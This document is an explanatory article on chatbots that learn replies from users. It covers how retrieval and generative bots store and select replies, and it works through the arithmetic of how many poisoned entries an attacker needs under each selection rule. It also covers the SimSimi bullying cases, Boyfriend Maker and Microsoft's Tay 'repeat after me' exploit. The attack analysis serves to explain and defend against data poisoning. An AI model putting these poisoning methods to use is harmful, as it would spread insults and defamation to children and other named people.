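# Chatbots that learn replies from their users, and how hostile users can steer them

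## How a chatbot learns several replies to one question

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Some chatbots give only replies that their developers wrote, while others take replies from their users, who may teach the program an answer on purpose or simply talk to it while it records what they type. Learning from users saves developers a lot of writing and lets a chatbot pick up slang, jokes and languages that nobody on the team knows. Most people teach harmless things, but some teach insults, propaganda or lies about a named person, which the chatbot then repeats to strangers who don't know where they came from.

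Chatbots that learn replies from their users are older than modern language models. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, recognised keywords and answered with prepared phrases, but it did not learn. Jabberwacky, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter began in 1988, and its successor Cleverbot learned their replies from conversation. SimSimi, a phone app, lets anonymous users enter a phrase and a reply to it. Large language models compose new sentences, but some of their operators train them on users' conversations or ratings, so users still influence the replies other people read.

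How far a hostile user can steer a chatbot depends on fairly ordinary engineering choices: how the program stores replies, when it matches a new message to a stored question, and which reply it picks when that question has several.

### Questions, answers and reply sets

The basic unit is the question-and-answer pair, which consists of a stored user message and a reply the chatbot may give to it. The "question" can be any message, such as "Good morning".

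AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language) is a format for writing such pairs by hand. Its designer, Wallace, calls each pair a category, which has a pattern that describes the user's message and a template that holds the reply (*AIML 2.0 Working Draft*, 2014). The best-known AIML chatbot is ALICE, which won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike conversation, in 2000 and 2001. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace counts roughly 41,000 categories in ALICE, compared with about 200 in ELIZA, and credits more than 500 volunteers with helping to develop ALICE.

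Designers often write several replies to a question they expect, because people ask the same thing more than once and a program that always answers "How are you?" with the same sentence soon sounds mechanical. AIML has a tag for this called *random*. The example in the specification gives three replies to the one-word input "purpose", all variations on saying that the bot is there to help, so a user who types the word twice can get two different answers. A question's reply set is all the replies that a chatbot has stored for it.

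A chatbot that learns from users builds up sets of replies without anybody designing them. If it asks ten people how they are, it will get perhaps six or seven different answers. If it records all ten, it has a set of replies to that question and a record of which were common.

AIML also lets many questions share one reply. A botmaster (Wallace's word for someone who writes a bot) can write one answer to "hello" and redirect "hi", "howdy", "hallo" and "hi there" to it. This is convenient for the botmaster, but anyone who can change the answer to "hello" can change the bot's reply to all five greetings.

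### Matching a message to a stored question

A retrieval chatbot looks up its replies in a collection of question-reply pairs. It matches each incoming message to a stored question, then chooses from the replies paired with that question.

ChatterBot, a Python library, is a convenient example because its code is public. A new ChatterBot program starts with no stored replies. Each time a user types a statement, the library saves it with the text it was responding to. If the bot displays "Do you like hats?" and the user types "Only in winter", the library saves the bot's line as the question and the user's line as the answer. The bot can then reply "Only in winter" to anyone who asks whether it likes hats.

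The crudest way to match messages is to require identical text. Even then, the text needs some cleaning first, since "How are you?" and "how are you" should count as the same message. AIML removes punctuation and ignores capitals before comparing text.

Exact matching fails when somebody phrases a question in a new way, so AIML patterns may contain wildcards, symbols that stand for any words. A pattern can match any message that contains a certain keyword, or any sentence that begins with "who is". Two patterns often fit the same message, so Wallace sets an order of priority. The ordinary star wildcard ranks last. An exact word ranks above it, and some other wildcards and a special mark rank higher still. Suppose a bot has a general pattern for "who is" followed by anything, and its template forwards the question to an online information service. If somebody then adds a category for "who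 is" followed by a particular name, the bot uses the new category whenever a user asks about that name, because it matches word for word. The bot still uses the general pattern for other names.

ChatterBot's documentation specifies that a comparison function takes two statements and returns a value from 0, for the lowest possible similarity, to 1, for the highest. The example in ChatterBot's *Logic Adapters* uses a function based on the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This function handles typing errors well but meaning badly. For example, "what is your name" is one character away from "what is your game" but far from "who are you", even though most people would accept the same answer to the first and last questions.

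Sentence vectors deal with that problem. A neural network converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. The chatbot converts the incoming message in the same way and finds the stored question with the nearest vector, commonly by comparing the angle between the two. "Who are you" should then be close to "what is your name". ChatterBot's documentation lists this kind of search among the features of 2025.

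Loose matching lets a chatbot use each stored pair, including hostile ones, to answer more messages. If a user plants an insult as a reply to "how are you", exact matching shows it only to people who type those words, while vector matching may also show it to people who type "how's it going" or "you ok?", even if the user who planted it never thought of those phrases.

Loose matching can also work against an attacker. If the chatbot already has many replies stored for a question, it may match users' messages to that entry instead of the attacker's near-duplicate, and users will then mostly get the ordinary replies. ChatterBot searches through candidate matches and stops at the first one whose similarity reaches a set threshold, so which of two near-identical questions it matches depends on the threshold and the order of the search results. An outsider would have trouble predicting this without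 access to the code and the database.

### Choosing from the reply set

Once the program has chosen a stored question, it fetches every reply recorded for that question. ChatterBot's *How logic adapters select a response* describes three ways to pick one: the first reply in the list, the most frequent reply, or a random one. Developers can also write their own rule.

The short description on ChatterBot's download page mentions only frequency, stating that the bot returns the most likely response "based on how frequently each response is issued" by the people it talks to. In the code, however, the developer can set how the bot chooses among responses. Two bots with the same library and database can therefore behave quite differently under attack because their developers chose different values for this one parameter.

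Choosing a reply "at random" can also mean two different things. AIML's *random* tag draws uniformly from the listed replies, so each of four replies has a one in four chance. ChatterBot's random rule also draws uniformly, but from a list of stored statements, and the matching code does not appear to merge repeats before it passes the list on. If five users have typed the same answer, it seems to be in the list five times, making it five times as likely to be chosen as an answer typed once. This is based on a reading of the code, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

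Choosing the most frequent reply filters out rare bad ones. If fifty people answer a greeting with "fine, thanks" and one answers with gibberish, the bot will pick "fine, thanks". ChatterBot also uses agreement to choose a reply when a program runs several matching components at once, each of which proposes a reply with a confidence score. If two components propose "Good morning" with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, and a third proposes "Good night" with 0.7, the bot replies "Good morning" because two components agreed. This is sensible when the components are independent, but counting users' entries this way assumes that ten entries come from ten people who mean well, when one person can type all ten.

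Before choosing a reply, ChatterBot's matching code leaves out those the bot has repeated recently in the same conversation. It can also leave out replies that contain any word on a list the developer supplies. According to a comment in the code, this list could keep a bot from swearing during a demonstration to an audience. A list of swear words would catch much casual vandalism, but not a politely worded sentence that accuses a real person of theft.

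Developers can also switch learning off. A ChatterBot program learns from each new input unless its developer sets an option called `read_only`, which makes it answer only from what it already has. This keeps out new hostile material, but anything hostile that users entered earlier stays in the database until someone deletes it.

### How many entries an attacker needs

Suppose users have taught a chatbot three replies to "How are you?". They have taught the first one five times, the second three times and the third twice, which makes ten entries. An attacker then teaches a fourth reply, an insult, ten times. What is the chance that the next person who asks gets the insult?

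If the chatbot chooses equally among the four distinct replies, the chance of the insult is 1/4, regardless of the counts. If it chooses replies in proportion to their frequency, the chance is 1/2, because ten of the twenty entries are hostile. If it always chooses the most frequent reply, the chance is 1, because the insult has ten entries and the next most frequent reply has five, so everyone who asks gets the insult until the counts change.

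An attacker can spend the same effort differently, say by teaching once only, or by teaching ten different insults once each.

| Selection rule | One insult, taught once | One insult, taught ten times | Ten different insults, taught once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw from distinct replies | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10/13 |
| Draw follows frequency | 1/11 | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Most frequent reply wins | 0 | 1 | 0 |
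| First stored reply wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a different weakness. Under the equal draw, repeating a reply doesn't make it more likely to be chosen, but a single hostile entry is still chosen a quarter of the time, and ten variants are chosen more than three quarters of the time. Under the most-frequent rule, an isolated hostile reply or ten different insults have no effect, but once a single hostile reply becomes more frequent than the leading one, the bot gives it every time. Taking the first reply makes a late attacker harmless, assuming the database returns replies in the order in which people entered them, but whoever answers first determines the bot's reply permanently, and the bot never varies its answer.

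Frequency-weighted drawing is the only one of the four rules under which an attacker's influence grows smoothly with effort. If ordinary users have made N entries and the attacker makes n, the chance of a hostile reply is n/(N + n). Against ten ordinary entries, the attacker needs ten for an even chance and ninety for a 90% chance. Popular questions are harder to take over, because an attacker facing ten thousand ordinary entries needs ten thousand for an even chance.

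The most-frequent rule protects a popular question less than one might expect, because an attacker only has to outnumber the leading reply. If a question has 1,000 ordinary entries spread over several hundred answers, and the most common answer has 20, then 21 entries of the same hostile reply will make the chatbot give that reply every time. Under frequency-weighted drawing, it would give that reply about 2% of the time.

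In ChatterBot's version of the rule, twenty may be enough, because the code keeps the later of two tied replies. The selection function counts how often each reply answers the statement it receives, but the matching component passes it the user's own wording instead of the stored question that matched. If that wording is new, every count should be zero, so all the replies tie and the bot picks the last one in the list, however rare it is. This looks like an oversight, and it means that someone who applied the arithmetic above to this bot could still mispredict its reply.

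All of this assumes that ordinary users have already taught the bot replies to the question. If nobody has taught it a reply to "Who is" followed by the name of a private person, perhaps a pupil at a school, one hostile entry becomes the only reply. Every selection rule then picks that entry, whether the rule draws replies with equal probability, weights them by frequency, or takes the most frequent or the first. Before the attack, a user who typed the name would have got a stock phrase or the answer to a loosely similar question. Afterwards, the user gets the hostile reply because its stored question closely matches what they typed.

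Wallace reports in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that the messages people send the bot roughly follow Zipf's law, meaning that a few messages are extremely common and a great many are each rare. He therefore writes replies to the most common messages first. This is clearly right for an author with limited time, and users who volunteer to teach a bot probably end up doing something similar, since many of them will try the same greetings. But it leaves the bot with many replies to greetings and none to the names of private people, where a bad reply can do more harm. An insult in answer to "hello" annoys somebody for a moment, while a false accusation in answer to a child's name can do lasting damage to the child's reputation at school.

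### Chatbots that generate their replies

Most current chatbots generate a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time instead of looking up whole sentences. They use a language model that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The model learns from pairs of questions and replies during training, but the chatbot has no table of these pairs for an operator to inspect.

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, set out the usual arrangement. The training set consists of context-response pairs, in which the context is the last few turns of a conversation and the response is the next thing somebody said. Developers commonly start with a general language model and train it further on these pairs. Training adjusts the model so as to maximise the log-probability of each response given its context. For a context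 c and a response r made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, this is

$$\log p(r \mid c) = \sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

where r with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens that come before token t. In words, the model looks at the context and the reply so far, predicts the next token, and earns a better score the more probability it gave to the token that really came next. The sum over tokens gives the log-probability of the whole reply.

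Now suppose that one context occurs many times in the data with different replies. Reply i occurs nᵢ times, and there are N occurrences altogether. If the model gives reply i the probability pᵢ, this context contributes

$$\sum_i n_i \log p_i$$

to the total, and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. What is the best choice? Moving a sliver of probability onto reply i improves the score at a rate of nᵢ/pᵢ. If that rate were higher for one reply than for another, shifting probability from the second to the first would raise the total. At the optimum the rates must therefore be equal, so each pᵢ is proportional to its nᵢ, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

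$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

The best fit reproduces the frequencies in the data.

In the example, the four replies occur 5, 3, 2 and 10 times, and the last is the insult. The best-fitting model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50, for a total score of about −24.2 in natural logarithms. A model that gave each reply 0.25 would score −27.7. A model that gave the insult 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 would score −46.4, because each occurrence of a reply with a very low probability lowers the score sharply. The score doesn't depend on whether a reply is true or kind, so if half of the recorded answers to a greeting are insults, training succeeds when the model insults half of the people who greet it.

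The trained model outputs probabilities, and developers must choose how to turn them into a reply. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities gives the same behavior as the frequency-weighted draw. Weeks and colleagues mention several other methods, including nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold and discards the rest. Suppose all four replies start with different words and the attacker has taught the insult only once, so that its probability is 1/11. The three ordinary openings then have a combined probability of 10/11, or about 91%, so a threshold of 90% excludes the insult. If the attacker teaches the insult ten times, its opening becomes the most likely one and the same threshold keeps it.

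Always taking the most likely token resembles the most-frequent rule but can produce a different reply. Suppose the attacker has taught the insult eight times, and the other 10 of the 18 entries are split among three ordinary replies that all begin with "I'm". The insult is the most common single reply, so a retrieval chatbot under the most-frequent rule would give it every time. The generative model picks the opening word first. It would pick "I'm", because 10 entries begin that way, and could then no longer produce the insult.

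### Why the effect on new questions is hard to predict

The frequency result holds for a context that the model sees often and has the capacity to fit exactly. In practice, developers usually start from a model that already has tendencies from earlier training, make a limited number of passes over the data, and stop well before a perfect fit. A context that includes several previous turns of conversation will also hardly ever occur twice in the same form. If two users type "How are you?", one after a complaint about the weather and the other after a joke, the model receives two different contexts.

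There are no frequencies for a context that never occurred in training, but the model still has to assign probabilities. It uses the same parameters for this as for everything else. A training step that makes an insult more probable after one greeting changes those shared parameters, so it also shifts the probabilities after other greetings, and perhaps after messages that are not greetings.

This can help or hinder an attacker. The model may pick up a general tendency to be rude and insult people in reply to questions the attacker never used, which a retrieval chatbot with exact matching cannot do. Or the ordinary examples may outweigh the hostile ones, so that the planted reply never appears, even in answer to the message it was paired with. Planting a single entry about a private person, which was certain to work on the retrieval chatbot, may now fail. One example among hundreds of thousands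 may have almost no effect, or it may determine the reply because the name is so rare that the model has little else to go on. The training formula alone is not enough to predict which of these will happen. Weeks and colleagues treated the effect of a small share of toxic conversations in a chatbot's training data as an open question and ran experiments.

Hostile replies are also harder to remove from a generative model than from a retrieval chatbot, where an operator who finds a hostile pair can simply delete it. Because a generative model doesn't store pairs as separate entries, its operator can only block certain outputs, go back to an earlier copy of the model, or, if anybody can still identify the offending examples, remove them and train again.

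### How users supply the material

Open learning is learning after release from material that anyone can supply. This material can take quite different forms, and a hostile user has to do something different for each.

The most direct form of learning is explicit teaching, in which a user tells the chatbot which reply to give to a message. SimSimi works this way, and AIML bots can too if their authors allow it. *Template element*, a reference page for Cotoba Agent, a dialogue platform that uses AIML, gives an example. A user tells the bot to remember that Timmy is their pet dog, and the bot uses a tag called *learnf* to create a new category that answers the question "Who is Timmy?" with "Your dog". By Wallace's definition, categories learned with *learnf* apply to everyone who talks to the bot, while those learned with a related tag, *learn*, apply only to the user who taught them. With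 *learnf*, a stranger who asks about Timmy is therefore also told that Timmy is their dog. The choice of tag determines whether a user can write replies that other people will read, and this reply could be hurtful if Timmy were a boy in someone's class.

A second form is implicit learning, in which the chatbot uses what people happen to say in conversation as examples of what to say itself. The classic example is Cleverbot, which Carpenter launched on the web in 2008. When a user types a message, Cleverbot searches its saved conversations for times when it produced that message itself, and answers with what a human said in response. ChatterBot works similarly, saving each message as a reply to the previous one.

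Implicit learning is more awkward for an attacker than explicit teaching. To plant an insult as the answer to a question, the attacker needs the bot to ask that question, then has to reply with the insult as though it were a natural response. A user can make this more likely by typing the question, because the bot also adds users' questions to its stock of things to say. The big advantage for an attacker is that implicit learning hides intent. Explicit teaching leaves a record that someone chose to teach a particular reply to a particular message, while a hostile line in a chat log appears among lines from people who were bored, joking or testing the bot.

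Generative chatbots can also learn from conversation if their developers periodically retrain them on recent chats, a practice known as dialog-based learning. A user's words then affect the replies only after the next round of training.

In preference feedback, the chatbot produces an answer, the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer uses the clicks as training data. A user who can only rate answers cannot write a reply for the chatbot to learn. They have to wait for the chatbot to produce something close to what they want, or prompt it to do so, and then give that answer a thumbs up.

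Some newer systems save records, such as notes or earlier answers, and consult them when a similar request arrives. The model itself does not change. This is close to the old retrieval chatbot, except that a language model reads the entry the search finds. If users share the saved records, one user can cause the system to save a record that shapes another user's answer.

Someone who uses these channels to change what a system says is engaged in data poisoning, which means supplying training or stored data with that aim. Plenty of bad material arrives without that aim. Wallace complains in the AIML draft that bots which learn from conversation fill up with nonsense that an editor must later remove, and he sums up the choice between writing replies and letting a bot learn them as "Creative writing vs. deleting garbage." The selection rule treats malicious and merely stupid entries alike, but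 the difference matters to the editor, because someone who is poisoning a bot can look at what gets through and try again.

Wallace had met this kind of user too. He writes in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that many people "try to deliberately sabotage the bot with false information", and he concluded that a learning bot would still need a human editor to sort good material from bad. In his own method, ALICE logged the messages it had no complete match for, and a human botmaster wrote the replies, starting with the most common messages. Users thus decided which questions the bot needed to answer, but the botmaster had to write every reply.

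## SimSimi: replies taught by anonymous users

The public writes SimSimi's replies, and the bot has no botmaster of the kind Wallace thought necessary. The Korean software studio ISMaker launched it in 2002 as a yellow cartoon ball for bored people to chat with (*simsim* is Korean for "bored"). Once a user has submitted a message with a reply to it, the app may give that reply to anyone who types the message. The company, now called SimSimi, advertises on its App Store page that tens of millions of people taught the bot every word by hand.

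*Hate Speech Detection in Chatbot Data Using KoELECTRA* (Shin, Chin and colleagues, 2021) reports that SimSimi had more than 100 million conversation pairs in 81 languages. Two of the six researchers worked for SimSimi. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, a 2025 study, reports 115 million pairs, 111 languages and over 400 million users. It also describes how the app asks the user to supply an answer when it has none for a message.

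How the app chooses among several stored replies is less clear. TNW's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) reports that the app searched its database and returned a random reply, and that it learned only what users entered by hand. TNW gives no source for the random choice, and a user could hardly tell it from a more complicated rule by chatting with the app. Even if the choice was random, it is unclear whether a reply taught five times was five times as likely to appear. By 2023 the company had described a more selective method to researchers. According to *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the app picks the most similar and appropriate reply using text similarity and an "internal context embedding", presumably a form of the sentence vectors described earlier.

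Reports also differ on whether SimSimi learned from ordinary conversation. Newstalk's *SimSimi* (2017) says it did, but TNW, Shin and colleagues, and the company all describe users explicitly teaching it replies.

### Thailand, 2012: swearing and politicians

SimSimi had no Thai replies when Thai users discovered it, but the first enthusiasts supplied them within a few weeks. According to Fierce Network's *Who is responsible for the actions of a self-learning artificial intelligence (AI)?*, they were keen to teach it politics and profanity, and parents soon complained to the Ministry of Culture about the words it used with their children. At the time, the developer reportedly screened Korean replies for swear words but not Thai ones.

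Siam Voices' *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) collects the newspaper reports of the official reaction. On Thursday 2 February, the head of the ministry's Culture Surveillance Bureau complained about swear words. On Friday, the culture minister, Sukumol Khunploem, blamed the app for "social degeneration" and for distance between family members. By Saturday, the information and communications technology minister, Anudith Nakornthap, was threatening prosecutions for libel.

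Many of the offensive replies came up when users typed the names of politicians, and people were posting screenshots of the results on Facebook. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reports Anudith's warning that people who posted libellous texts could face prosecution even if the program had produced the words. Someone who posted a screenshot, usually under a name and profile, could therefore get into trouble for a remark that an anonymous stranger had taught the app.

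Sukumol's ministry had meanwhile asked for the developer to be contacted about removing rude comments. PRI (2012) reported on 3 February that the developer had agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. PRI's reporter also tried to provoke the mascot by calling it fat, and got a weeping emoticon. That isn't much of a test, but what people saw did depend on what they typed.

According to reports from February 2012, the Thai government put pressure on SimSimi's developer and the company gave way. The Nation describes a request to the developer, while PRI and Siam Voices describe an agreement to remove words. Fierce Network calls the app "effectively banned" but explains that the developers chose to withdraw Thai language support under pressure. After that, the app answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". None of these reports mentions an order prohibiting the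 app, though many later accounts state that Thailand banned it. IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?*, for example, describes it as "reportedly banned".

The withdrawal also did not remove everything Thai users had objected to. Fierce Network found that a user who asked in English about the prime minister or her brother still got insults. Those replies belonged to the English entries, and apparently nobody had removed them.

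### Boyfriend Maker

A second app, Boyfriend Maker, had similar problems later that year. Made by the Japanese studio 36You, it let players design a virtual boyfriend and chat with him. Its chat engine could reuse words and phrases from one player's conversation in another's, at least within the same language and market. In late November 2012 Apple removed the app, which was rated 4+, from its store after reports of references to violent sexual acts and paedophilia.

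The engine appears to have come from SimSimi. If so, players could see sexual language that had entered the engine through someone else's chat, even if they had never heard of SimSimi or of teaching it replies. It is unclear where the worst lines came from, since the engine may also have drawn on song lyrics, films and logs of conversations between people. A tamer version, Boyfriend Plus, reached the App Store in April 2013.

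### Ireland, 2017: pupils look up their own names

In Ireland, the targets were schoolchildren, who had fewer ways to respond than Thai politicians did. By late March 2017 SimSimi was the most downloaded app in the Republic, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, and schools were sending parents letters and text messages about it. The app had an age rating of 16 in the app stores, but a teachers' union said some primary school pupils were using it.

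Pupils typed in their own names and read what other people had taught the app to reply. The Journal's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* quotes Cliona Curley of the charity CyberSafe Ireland, who described the method on the radio. If the app didn't recognise a name, she said, she could associate any phrase with it, and "everybody would see it as soon as they mention your name".

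IBTimes UK typed a few first names into SimSimi. "Emily" produced a sexual insult and advice to improve her grades, and "Suzanne" produced "is gay". The remark about grades suggests that a pupil wrote it about a particular classmate, but the app showed it to a journalist who had typed only a first name. Anyone called Emily could have read it and thought it was about her.

Names suit this kind of attack. The previous section showed that one entry is enough when a question has no other replies, and hardly anyone will have taught the app a pleasant reply to a twelve-year-old's full name. The attacker also knows what the victim will type, which is hard to guess with ordinary questions, because children who hear that an app has gossip about people will look themselves up. And because the app asked users for a reply whenever it had none, a pupil who typed a classmate's name out of curiosity could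 be prompted to write something about them.

Newstalk's reporter found that SimSimi didn't require an account, so pupils could write anonymously. Liam Hackett of the British anti-bullying campaign Ditch the Label told the BBC that this could make victims paranoid, because the words reached them through a robot and they had almost no chance of finding out who wrote them. The audience was also much larger than a classroom, since anyone using the app could type a victim's name and share the reply through Facebook or WhatsApp.

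### Why deleting entries one by one failed

In The Journal's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used*, one mother described trying to get abusive comments removed. She and other parents had searched for their children's names and found what she called "vile, vile comments" about each of them. She checked her teenage daughter's phone and found that the girl had never downloaded the app. The company told her she would have to wait 15 days for it to act on her complaint. She could also delete entries herself, but after a limited number, each deletion cost $1. Her complaint did not get all the comments removed.

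A friend who worked in IT suggested that she delete the app. This would have removed SimSimi from one phone, but the entries would have stayed in the company's database, where her daughter's classmates could still find them.

Deleting replies would have been a poor remedy even if it had been free. Suppose pupils have taught SimSimi ten insults as replies to a girl's name, and nobody has taught it any other reply. If her mother deletes nine, everyone who types the name will still get an insult, because the tenth is now the only reply.

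She would also have trouble finding all ten, because the app shows one reply at a time. If it picks among them at random with equal chances, her first attempt is sure to show her a new one. Once she has seen nine, each attempt has only a one in ten chance of showing the last, so she needs ten more on average. The expected total is

$$\frac{10}{10} + \frac{10}{9} + \frac{10}{8} + \dots + \frac{10}{1} \approx 29.3$$

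so she must type her daughter's name about 29 times to see every insult once, and she won't know when to stop because she doesn't know that there are ten. Deleting each entry as it appears would shorten the search, if deletions took effect at once. But the pupils can teach new insults for nothing in the meantime, and they can attach them to a nickname or a misspelling that she hasn't thought to check.

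### Switches, flags and protected names

The app already had several defences, including a setting that let users reduce how often it used bad words. Webwise's *Explained*, a guide for Irish parents, recommended setting this to "almost never". Newstalk's reporter deselected bad words, tried again, and gave up on the app after the next reply. A setting like this can at best protect the person who uses it. If a girl filters her own replies, her classmates can still read an insult about her.

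Users could also flag a reply. Newstalk lists four options: not interesting, sexually explicit, vulgar or violent, and other. It could not establish what happened to flagged replies. Webwise also lists cyberbullying, so either the company added that option later or Newstalk missed it.

The most relevant defence was the Name Protect Tool. According to Webwise, users could enter their name in the settings to stop anyone else from teaching SimSimi a response about it. This blocked insults before they were taught, so victims didn't have to search for each one. But victims had to know about the app to use the tool, and the girl whose mother complained had never installed it. Webwise mentions only new teaching, so it is unclear whether the tool also removed old entries. It is also unclear how the tool handled common names. If one Emily could protect "Emily", she would stop other users from teaching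 any reply to the word, but if the tool protected only full names, insults aimed at a first name would get through.

The company eventually blocked the whole country. From Wednesday 29 March 2017, SimSimi answered every message from the Republic of Ireland with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". This stopped Irish children from seeing the replies much sooner than the 15 days offered to the complaining mother, and nobody had to decide which entries were abusive, but it also stopped every harmless conversation. The app still worked in Northern Ireland, where local police were warning parents about it after an officer had tried it for two minutes. Blocking Irish users doesn't by itself delete anything, so whatever Irish pupils had written may have remained readable in Northern Ireland.

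### Brazil, 2018

A year later much the same thing happened in Brazil. The complaints concerned sexual language, bullying and death threats, and caused particular alarm because the app was popular with children. SimSimi stopped operating in the country in April 2018. The developer called the suspension inevitable, saying the app had had "a significant negative social impact in Brazil" in the preceding days.

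That was at least the third time the company had turned the service off for a country or a language after users had taught it abusive replies. By April 2026, SimSimi was back in Brazil's App Store, still inviting users to teach the bot.

### Rating replies by hand and by machine

A list of swear words is not enough to screen millions of replies, so the company recruited members of the public to judge them. According to Shin and colleagues, at least ten panellists, whose reliability the company had checked, read each reply and decided whether it broke the content rules. The reply's "bad word" score was the share who said it did, so a reply that four out of ten panellists objected to scored 0.4.

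The rules covered seven kinds of material: explicit sexual content, extreme violence or encouragement of dangerous acts, bullying, sexual descriptions of children, hatred towards a group, disasters and other tragedies, and fraud, gambling, drugs or illegal sales. The researchers drew a random sample of 351,432 rated replies, about 5% of the collection, so the whole collection must have held about seven million replies and at least 70 million individual judgements. The rated replies were still only a small part of a database with more than 100 million pairs.

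A program that could make the same judgement would help with the rest. Shin and colleagues started with a version of KoELECTRA, a Korean language model, that other developers had adapted to detect hate speech. They trained it on 90% of their sample. They divided the replies into low, medium and high, with boundaries at scores of one third and two thirds, and tested the model on the remaining 10%. It put 86.1% of those replies in the right class.

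Shin and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.661. F1 is high for a class only when the model finds most of its members and seldom puts other replies into it. They describe the score as an average weighted by class size, but this can't be right if it comes from the same test as the 13.9% error rate. If a model misclassifies a share *e* of the replies, its weighted F1 is at least 1 − 1.5*e*, which here is about 0.79. The score is more likely a plain average of the three classes. If harmless replies were the largest class, as seems probable, the model did well on those and considerably worse on the medium and high classes, the ones a moderator cares about.

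One cause of the model's mistakes was unusual spelling. People write to chatbots with odd spacing, symbols inside words and deliberate misspellings, and the misclassified sentences averaged 1.33 spelling errors, against 1.17 for the others. Another cause was incorrect human ratings. The panellists gave a score of 0.0 to a slang phrase urging Korean men to kill themselves, presumably because they didn't recognise it, and the model rated it low too.

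Given what happened in Ireland, the most serious limitation is that the panel and the model both rated replies without the messages that prompted them. Shin and colleagues noticed this mainly because it caused false alarms. When a user had typed "gay" and the stored reply was that gay people are cool, the model rated the reply medium, although only about one panellist in ten had objected. The same omission can also hide abuse. A reply such as "is gay" or "needs to improve her grades" contains no name and may look fairly mild, but it becomes bullying when the stored question is the name of a girl at a particular school. Shin and colleagues recommend training on the message and reply together, which might also help detect such abuse, though a model would still have to recognise a private person's name and interpret a remark about her.

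These figures come from an experiment with Korean replies. The company does not appear to have published comparable figures for the filters used in the app, or for any other language.

### The app in 2026

SimSimi still works in essentially the same way. In its App Store description, as of June 2026, the company calls the official bot "Everyone's SimSimi", which anyone can teach and which learns as it has since 2002. The app now also has Personal SimSimis, each with one owner, who can let the bot chat automatically or type the replies themselves, so a user may be talking to a stranger rather than a bot. One reviewer wrote that the bot told her to follow it on Instagram, then named a different account when she asked again. It also asked where she lived. Other users may have taught the bot to advertise their accounts, or a person may have been typing the replies.

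Users can report any content that another user created, and the company says it tries to act quickly against the account responsible. That suggests it can now connect at least some entries with an account, which would be an improvement on the situation Newstalk described in 2017. The company restricts the app by age because, it says, "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed" despite heavy investment. On the same page, it tells users who worry that SimSimi can see them through the camera that it can't, and that it says "I'm watching you" because someone taught it to.

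## Microsoft's Tay: a chatbot manipulated within a day

In March 2016, a year before SimSimi's trouble in Ireland, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Users certainly got Tay to post racist sentences, but they could do that without teaching it anything. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how much Tay learned from them, though people usually say that users taught it to be racist.

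### The launch and the withdrawal

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team launched Tay on Wednesday 23 March. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman to entertain people aged 18 to 24, who could write to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

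Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, described the company's preparations in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the apology he published on 25 March. Microsoft had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It also had an encouraging precedent in XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which some 40 million people were using. Lee wrote that Microsoft wanted a larger group to talk to Tay because that was how it "expected to learn more and for the AI to get better and better". This could mean that Tay would learn automatically from users' messages, or that engineers would read the conversations and improve the program. Automatic learning would be much easier for an attacker to exploit, but Lee doesn't say which he meant.

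Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. They baited the bot more or less at random for nearly six hours. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat anything he wrote after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

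Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, then took the bot offline about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had more than 50,000 followers and had posted over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review, or about 100 a minute. If reading a tweet takes three seconds, Microsoft would have needed five moderators reading without a break to keep up.

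Microsoft's first explanations differed. In a statement on Thursday, which Ingram quotes, the company blamed Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The same day, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" in a statement to the trade magazine eWeek (*Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants*, 2016). Lee then said in his apology that some people had mounted a coordinated attack and "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He promised to fix the vulnerability but did not describe it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and had to shut it down again after it posted about drugs.

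### Echoing on request

A "repeat after me" function doesn't require learning. The program copies the user's sentence into its next reply and can then discard it. An attacker who wants ten offensive tweets has to make ten requests, and those requests don't change how the bot replies to other users.

Repeating a user's sentence would be harmless in a private chat, since only that user would read it. On Twitter, though, Tay's reply was a public post from an account Microsoft ran. The attacker could also take a screenshot that left out the request, so strangers would think Tay had come up with the sentence on its own. One message to Tay was enough to produce something that anyone could read and pass on, whereas a SimSimi user had to store an insult and wait for somebody to type the right words.

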